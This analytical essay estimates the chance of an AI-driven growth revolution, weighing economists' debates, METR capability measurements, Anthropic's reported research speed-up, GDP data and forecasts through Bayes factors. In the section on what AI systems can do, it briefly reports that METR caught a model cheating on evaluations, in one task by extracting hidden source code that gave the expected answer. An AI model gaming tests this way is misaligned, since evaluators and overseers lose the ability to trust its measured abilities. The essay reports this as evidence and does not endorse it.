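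The same piece of evidence usually has different factors for a lifetime and for a decade. Suppose AI systems pass a test that they are 10 times as likely to pass if an AI revolution comes within a decade, and 5 times as likely to pass if one comes later in the next 80 years, as they are if none comes in that time. Passing would raise the probability of an AI revolution within 80 years from 15 to 50 percent, but the probability of one within a decade only from 2.2 to 13 percent. Much of the evidence about AI similarly bears more on whether a revolution will come than on when.

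### From capable AI to faster growth

The usual argument for an AI revolution is that AI will become able to do most human work, and that such AI will change growth as much as industrialization did. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) put the chance of sufficiently advanced AI this century above 30 percent, and the chance of explosive growth if it came above a third. The chance of both is therefore more than 10 percent.

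In spring 2023, when GPT-4 was new, the economist Matt Clancy and the research scientist Tamay Besiroglu debated how AI would affect economic growth. *The Great Inflection?*, their published exchange, considers AI that can do most or all of the tasks people do now. Besiroglu thought such AI was about 80 percent likely this century. If it came, he gave a 65 percent chance of explosive growth, meaning at least ten times the average rate of the past century for at least a decade. Clancy gave 10 to 20 percent. Multiplying each estimate by Besiroglu's 80 percent puts the chance of explosive growth this century at 52 percent using Besiroglu's figure and 8 to 16 percent using Clancy's.

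AI has improved a great deal since then, but that is relevant mainly to the 80 percent, because the 65 percent and the 10 to 20 percent are conditional on AI being able to do the work.

This limits how much evidence about AI's abilities can raise the lifetime estimate. Suppose a person starts with a 15 percent chance of an AI revolution in her lifetime, thinks it would require AI that can do most human work, and then becomes certain that such AI is about to arrive. Her new estimate can't be higher than the chance she gives to faster growth once such AI arrives. If she agrees with Besiroglu, that chance is 65 percent, and her evidence can have a Bayes factor of at most about 10. With Davidson's one-third, the limit is 2.8, and with Clancy's 20 percent it is 1.4. Clancy's 10 percent is below her starting estimate, so she can't consistently hold both.

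### The argument about bottlenecks

Davidson argues that AI could cause explosive growth by restarting Kremer's feedback loop, with AI systems in place of extra people. He also finds that many ordinary growth models predict explosive growth once machines can replace workers. Extra laptops are currently useful only if there are people to use them. If AI can use them, a shortage of people no longer limits investment.

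Clancy replies with a model by the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones. In the model, inventing something requires completing many different tasks. If machines do half the tasks instantly, the other half still take as long as before unless workers retrain and move to them. With that extra help, progress becomes at most twice as fast.

He also assumes that each task takes 1 percent more hours every year, because new ideas get harder to find. If machines take over 1 percent of the tasks each year, the freed workers exactly cover the extra hours, and growth stays at 2 percent. This fits the twentieth century, when people automated a lot of work without growth speeding up.

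In this model, if machines suddenly take over a share s of the tasks, progress becomes 1/(1 − s) times as fast, so a tenfold speed-up requires them to take over 90 percent. That speed-up would fade unless machines kept taking over about a tenth of the remaining tasks every year, because problems would get harder about ten times as fast.

Besiroglu accepts that some tasks will hold AI back, but he thinks that even if AI could never do a quarter of all tasks, automating the rest could multiply output by 10 to 100. Spread over a century, that increase would add only 2.3 to 4.7 percent a year. Over 20 years, it would add 12 to 26 percent a year, which is below the usual threshold for explosive growth but far above any growth rate the world economy has reached.

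Clancy and Besiroglu disagree mostly about the pace of automation. Besiroglu expects it to take decades at most, because companies can add computing power much faster than a population can add workers. Clancy answers that firms have always been able to build more machines and had good reason to automate whatever was expensive. His point is strong against technologies that replace workers one task at a time, but weaker against AI that could do nearly everything, because no earlier machine came close to that. Davidson thought it less than 50 percent likely that some bottleneck would prevent 30 percent growth, though he said he had spent very little time on the question.

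### What AI systems can do

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in September 2026 that people may look back on the company's new model, GPT-6 Astra, as the point when AGI arrived. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* describes one result behind such claims. Astra scored 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, which tests how efficiently a system learns new skills in unfamiliar puzzles. But it used supporting software that rival companies can't use, and in the neutral setup it scored 62.7 percent. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, says that even mastering it wouldn't prove AGI, because closed puzzles don't capture the open-ended difficulty of the real world.

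METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of the tasks they can complete by how long those tasks take people. On its original plot, this length doubled about every four months. The measurements have become less reliable as models have improved. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how METR treated cheating. METR caught the model cheating more often than any other public model it had tested in the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

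In November, METR published its update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new tests include much longer tasks and some that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models do worse at judgement than at coding. In one test, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff didn't consider any of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

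This weakness matters a great deal if Clancy's model is right. If AI did 80 percent of research work instantly, but people still had to choose the questions and judge the answers, research would be at most five times as fast.

Results from real work are also less impressive than benchmark scores. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* tracks the length of research tasks that OpenAI's systems can complete inside the company with 80 percent success. From June to October 2026, that length grew far more slowly than METR's trend implied. Naam says benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark, while real work is messy. He makes little use of data from Anthropic because it hasn't published comparable detail.

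*GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) tests models on valuable work in fields such as chip design, law and biology, and the best model scores 12 percent. New benchmarks usually start with low scores because their designers want room for improvement, so this score doesn't mean that AI can do only 12 percent of such work. Kan, Megalaa and Patel expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few sectors, and they leave out government, real estate and insurance. A revolution in growth would have to reach far beyond those sectors.

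### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

If AI restarts the feedback between ideas and growth, the effect is most likely to appear first at AI companies. They have the best models before anyone else, and their staff know how to use them.

In August 2026 Anthropic said in a public report that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate there was just under a twofold speedup, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also considered it plausible that the true speedup was more than twofold.

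METR's staff then spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its researchers. Their main conclusion was that by October 2026, Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025 (quoted by the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). METR based this partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score. The table adds figures from Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

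| Estimate | Pace compared with before October 2025 |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| Anthropic's models on the index | 1.9 times (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same, under other methods of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| All developers' models on the index | 1.4 times |

METR is confident that Anthropic didn't get faster by expanding its training computation more quickly. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the present acceleration. If so, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times what it was.

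The public can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that publishing the causes of the speed-up could help others go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions, but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

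The figure may also be too high. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports two reasons that METR itself gives. The index measures tasks that are easy to check, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison. The 1.4 for all developers is also a reason for caution about the industry as a whole.

How much this speed-up should change anyone's mind depends on how likely it would have been even if AI were not starting a revolution. Suppose a speed-up of this size by 2026 had a 60 percent chance if today's AI is the start of a revolution, and a 20 percent chance if it is a useful technology like those before it. The Bayes factor is then 3, which would raise a 9 percent credence that AI is starting a revolution to 23 percent. But someone who has already raised her credence because of benchmark scores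 can't also apply the full factor, since METR's estimate comes largely from the same kind of scores.

### Whether the speed-up can sustain itself

A faster pace of research need not keep getting faster. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when AI progress would accelerate by itself, even if companies stopped adding researchers and computing power. In their model, this happens if

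(return to research) × (effect of capability on research) × (effect of algorithms on capability) > 1

The return to research is the rate at which algorithms improve divided by the rate at which research effort grows. Both have roughly tripled each year, so the return is about 1. To estimate how much better algorithms raise capability, an improved algorithm is treated as equivalent to more computing power. The Epoch index rises by about 6.5 points when computing power grows 2.7-fold (one unit on a natural logarithmic scale). Each extra point on the index therefore has to raise research productivity by more than about 15 percent (1/6.5).

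Cunningham and colleagues compare this with what Anthropic's engineers say. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers said that AI made them about four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so a fourfold gain is about 9 percent a point. That is below the threshold, and Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers probably overstated the gain. They conclude that the feedback isn't yet strong enough to sustain itself, though it seems to be getting stronger.

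The conclusion depends heavily on the inputs. In one estimate they cite, algorithms improve tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research effort still tripled, the threshold would fall to about 7 percent a point, so 9 percent would be enough. Research effort may also be growing faster than they assume, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power devoted to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

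The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports a newer figure from METR's investigation. Staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, twice what they had said about an earlier model a few months before. If the newer model scores less than about 4.5 points higher on the index, that doubling is a gain of more than 15 percent per point. But the figures come from informal Slack polls, which METR considers very weak evidence. Doing one task 12 times as fast may also raise a person's overall productivity by much less, because they may spend most of the day waiting for an experiment to finish.

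*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) gives a reason not to rely on the observed pace of progress alone. In its model, the feedback from AI self-improvement can become self-amplifying before any acceleration is visible, and progress can be rapid without self-amplification. METR found no bottleneck likely to stop progress in the next 12 months, but it changed its view of the bottlenecks several times during the investigation and isn't confident in the result.

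Even if AI research sustained its own acceleration and became several times faster, most of the economy might carry on as before. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that raise economic output, and they think the narrow ones are more likely to accelerate in the near term. Computers can quickly check whether an algorithm runs faster, which lets AI practise on such problems millions of times, but they can't check a business strategy or a building project in the same way.

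### What has reached the economy

The American economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026 (Brown, 2026, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*), its fastest growth in three years. *US economy roars ahead in third quarter, inflation remains high in October* (Khaleej Times, 2026) attributes part of that growth to AI-related investment. Business spending on equipment rose at an annual rate of 21.8 percent.

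US growth was 4.3 percent in the third quarter and 2.2 percent in the second. The average of the two, about 3.3 percent, is close to the 3.1 percent average since 1947, according to Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026). The official estimate for the third quarter had been 3.4 percent until November. Much of the revision came from new data on software prices, and the figure may change again, according to the Rio Times' *US Third Quarter Growth Revised Up to 4.3%* (2026). Explosive growth would be about seven times as fast as growth in the third quarter, and it would have to last for years and include the rest of the world.

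Spending on AI is also different from the output AI makes possible. A data centre adds to output while people are building it, whether or not anyone later finds a good use for it. Much of the spending went on imported equipment, which doesn't count towards American output, so Econbrowser calls the net contribution of AI investment modest.

Few firms report large gains from using AI. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives by Ivan Yotzov and others, in which nine in ten said AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by a total of 1.4 percent over the next three. That is less than half a percentage point a year, which would be too small a gain to count as a revolution.

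The strongest economic sign is AI companies' revenue. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of the leading companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at a rate of eightfold a year in 2026. Under Hanson's picture of a new growth mode, we would expect a small sector to grow much faster than everything else, as this one has.

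But growth this fast can't last. Revenue that started at a thousandth of world output and grew fivefold a year would equal all of it in a little over four years. Sceptics expect the growth to slow when AI is still a few percent of the economy, while believers expect it to continue until AI does a large part of the world's work. Revenue will be much better evidence for deciding between these views once the sector is larger.

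### The case for a normal technology

In the 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. They distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it, and getting people to change how they work, the last of which is slow. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they had rearranged their buildings and retrained their workers, which took decades. On this view, AI is like the many earlier general-purpose technologies that kept growth going without making it many times faster.

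The best case for this combines several of the findings above. AI does well where a computer can check the answer and worse where someone has to exercise judgement. Most firms that could use AI have seen no effect, although the models have improved enormously. Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that the models' poor results on METR's open-ended tasks didn't surprise him, Newsroom America reports. Politics may slow AI further. Cunningham and colleagues note that local opposition led to at least 20 American data centre projects being cancelled in the first three months of 2026.

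MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI could bring a century of progress in a decade or less, and they base their case on research instead of adoption. Once AI can do the work of human researchers, companies can expand research as fast as they add computing power. The effective number of American researchers grew by about 4.3 percent a year for most of the last century, which would multiply it 67-fold in 100 years. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing power is growing 3.3-fold a year. At that pace, a workforce of AI researchers that started out as large as the human one would grow 67-fold in three and a half years.

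Whether this would bring a century of progress depends on how much of research is thinking. A drug trial takes years because people have to take the drug and doctors have to see what happens. 67 times as many researchers wouldn't make the patients recover sooner, though they might find better drugs to test. People also had a century to build better laboratories while the number of researchers grew 67-fold, and three and a half years wouldn't be long enough to do the same.

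Narayanan and Kapoor give the better account of the present. Their argument from slow adoption is weakest for AI companies, which use new models immediately and, if METR is right, already benefit a great deal. It is also less convincing for AI that could reorganise a firm by itself than for electric motors, which required people to redesign the factory. Nobody has built such AI yet, so the present record can't show how fast it would spread.

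### Whether ordinary growth counts against a revolution

Davidson accepted in 2021 that the lack of any sign of explosive growth in economic data was a reason to doubt it would come within a couple of decades. Erdil thinks this lack is very weak evidence, because past transitions became visible so late. Both can be right, because the strength of the evidence depends on how soon the revolution is expected.

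Suppose the chance of clearly unusual growth by now would be 30 percent if an AI revolution were coming within a decade, and 5 percent otherwise. Ordinary growth then has a Bayes factor of 0.7/0.95, or 0.74, for a revolution within the decade. It lowers a 2.2 percent chance for the decade to 1.6 percent, and a 22 percent chance to 17 percent. The chance for a lifetime falls only from 15 to 14.5 percent, because most of it lies in later decades, and ordinary growth today is almost no evidence against a revolution then.

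Ordinary growth would be much stronger evidence against AI bringing explosive growth if AI could already do most human work. Suppose someone agrees with Besiroglu that such AI would have a 65 percent chance of bringing explosive growth, and thinks there is an 80 percent chance that this growth, if it came, would come within ten years. If growth were still ordinary ten years after AI became able to do most human work, her 65 percent should fall to 27 percent. Someone who began at 15 percent, in the middle of Clancy's range, should fall to about 3 percent.

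That test hasn't begun, unless Brockman is right about Astra. People who think AGI has arrived should expect growth to rise soon, or else concede that AGI matters less for growth than Besiroglu supposed. They can't excuse ordinary growth indefinitely by saying the technology is young.

### Current forecasts and the priors

Forecasts of an AI revolution are hard to compare because forecasters ask about different events. The table compares four estimates with the prior probability of an AI revolution in the same period. That prior combines Alexander's 30 percent chance of a technological revolution per lifetime with a 50 percent credence that AI would bring it. The last column shows how strong the evidence would have to be to move from the prior to the forecast.

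| Forecast | Event | Chance | Prior | Implied Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, 2021 | Explosive growth this century | over 10% | 15% | at least 0.6 |
| Clancy, 2023, using Besiroglu's 80% for the AI | Explosive growth this century | 8 to 16% | 15% | 0.5 to 1.1 |
| Besiroglu, 2023 | Explosive growth this century | 52% | 15% | 6 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, 2026 | AI's impact at least as large as agriculture's by 2040 | 35% | 3% | 17 |

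Davidson's lower bound and Clancy's estimate are close to the historical prior or below it, so the prior alone supports about that much confidence, without any evidence about AI. Clancy's doubts about growth are a reason for a lower estimate.

The institute's experts are the most confident relative to the prior, mainly because their deadline is near. If only half of their 35 percent involves a change in growth, the implied factor falls from 17 to about 7. A factor of 7 is easier to justify with a twofold speed-up at one company and rapidly improving benchmarks, but it still requires AI's effects to spread through the economy within 14 years.

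Forecasts about AI research are bolder still. Cunningham and colleagues report that in May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 percent chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. This is a forecast of AI capability, not economic growth. If such a system had a one-third chance of leading to a revolution, and half of those revolutions came by 2036, Clark's 60 percent would imply a 10 percent chance of an AI revolution in the next decade. Raising the probability from 2.2 percent to 10 percent would take a Bayes factor of 5, far less than his forecast seems to require.

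Forecasters also disagree about whether AI is progressing faster than predicted. The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027* describes AI taking over AI research within a few years. Thezvi says the speed-up METR found at Anthropic puts the world several months ahead of that scenario, while Naam says OpenAI's systems are far behind it on real research tasks. These claims use different measures at different companies. Benchmark scores at Anthropic can rise twice as fast as before while the length of real tasks that OpenAI's systems can complete grows slowly, especially if progress is concentrated on work that is easy to check.

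The evidence surprised some of the people closest to it. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to thezvi, and METR's team hadn't expected a substantial one. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) now considers it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold in July. A forecaster who had expected little acceleration should now expect automated AI research sooner. She should change her date for a revolution in growth by less, because the surprise was about how fast AI improves on well-specified tasks, and she may have learned nothing new about the rest of the economy.
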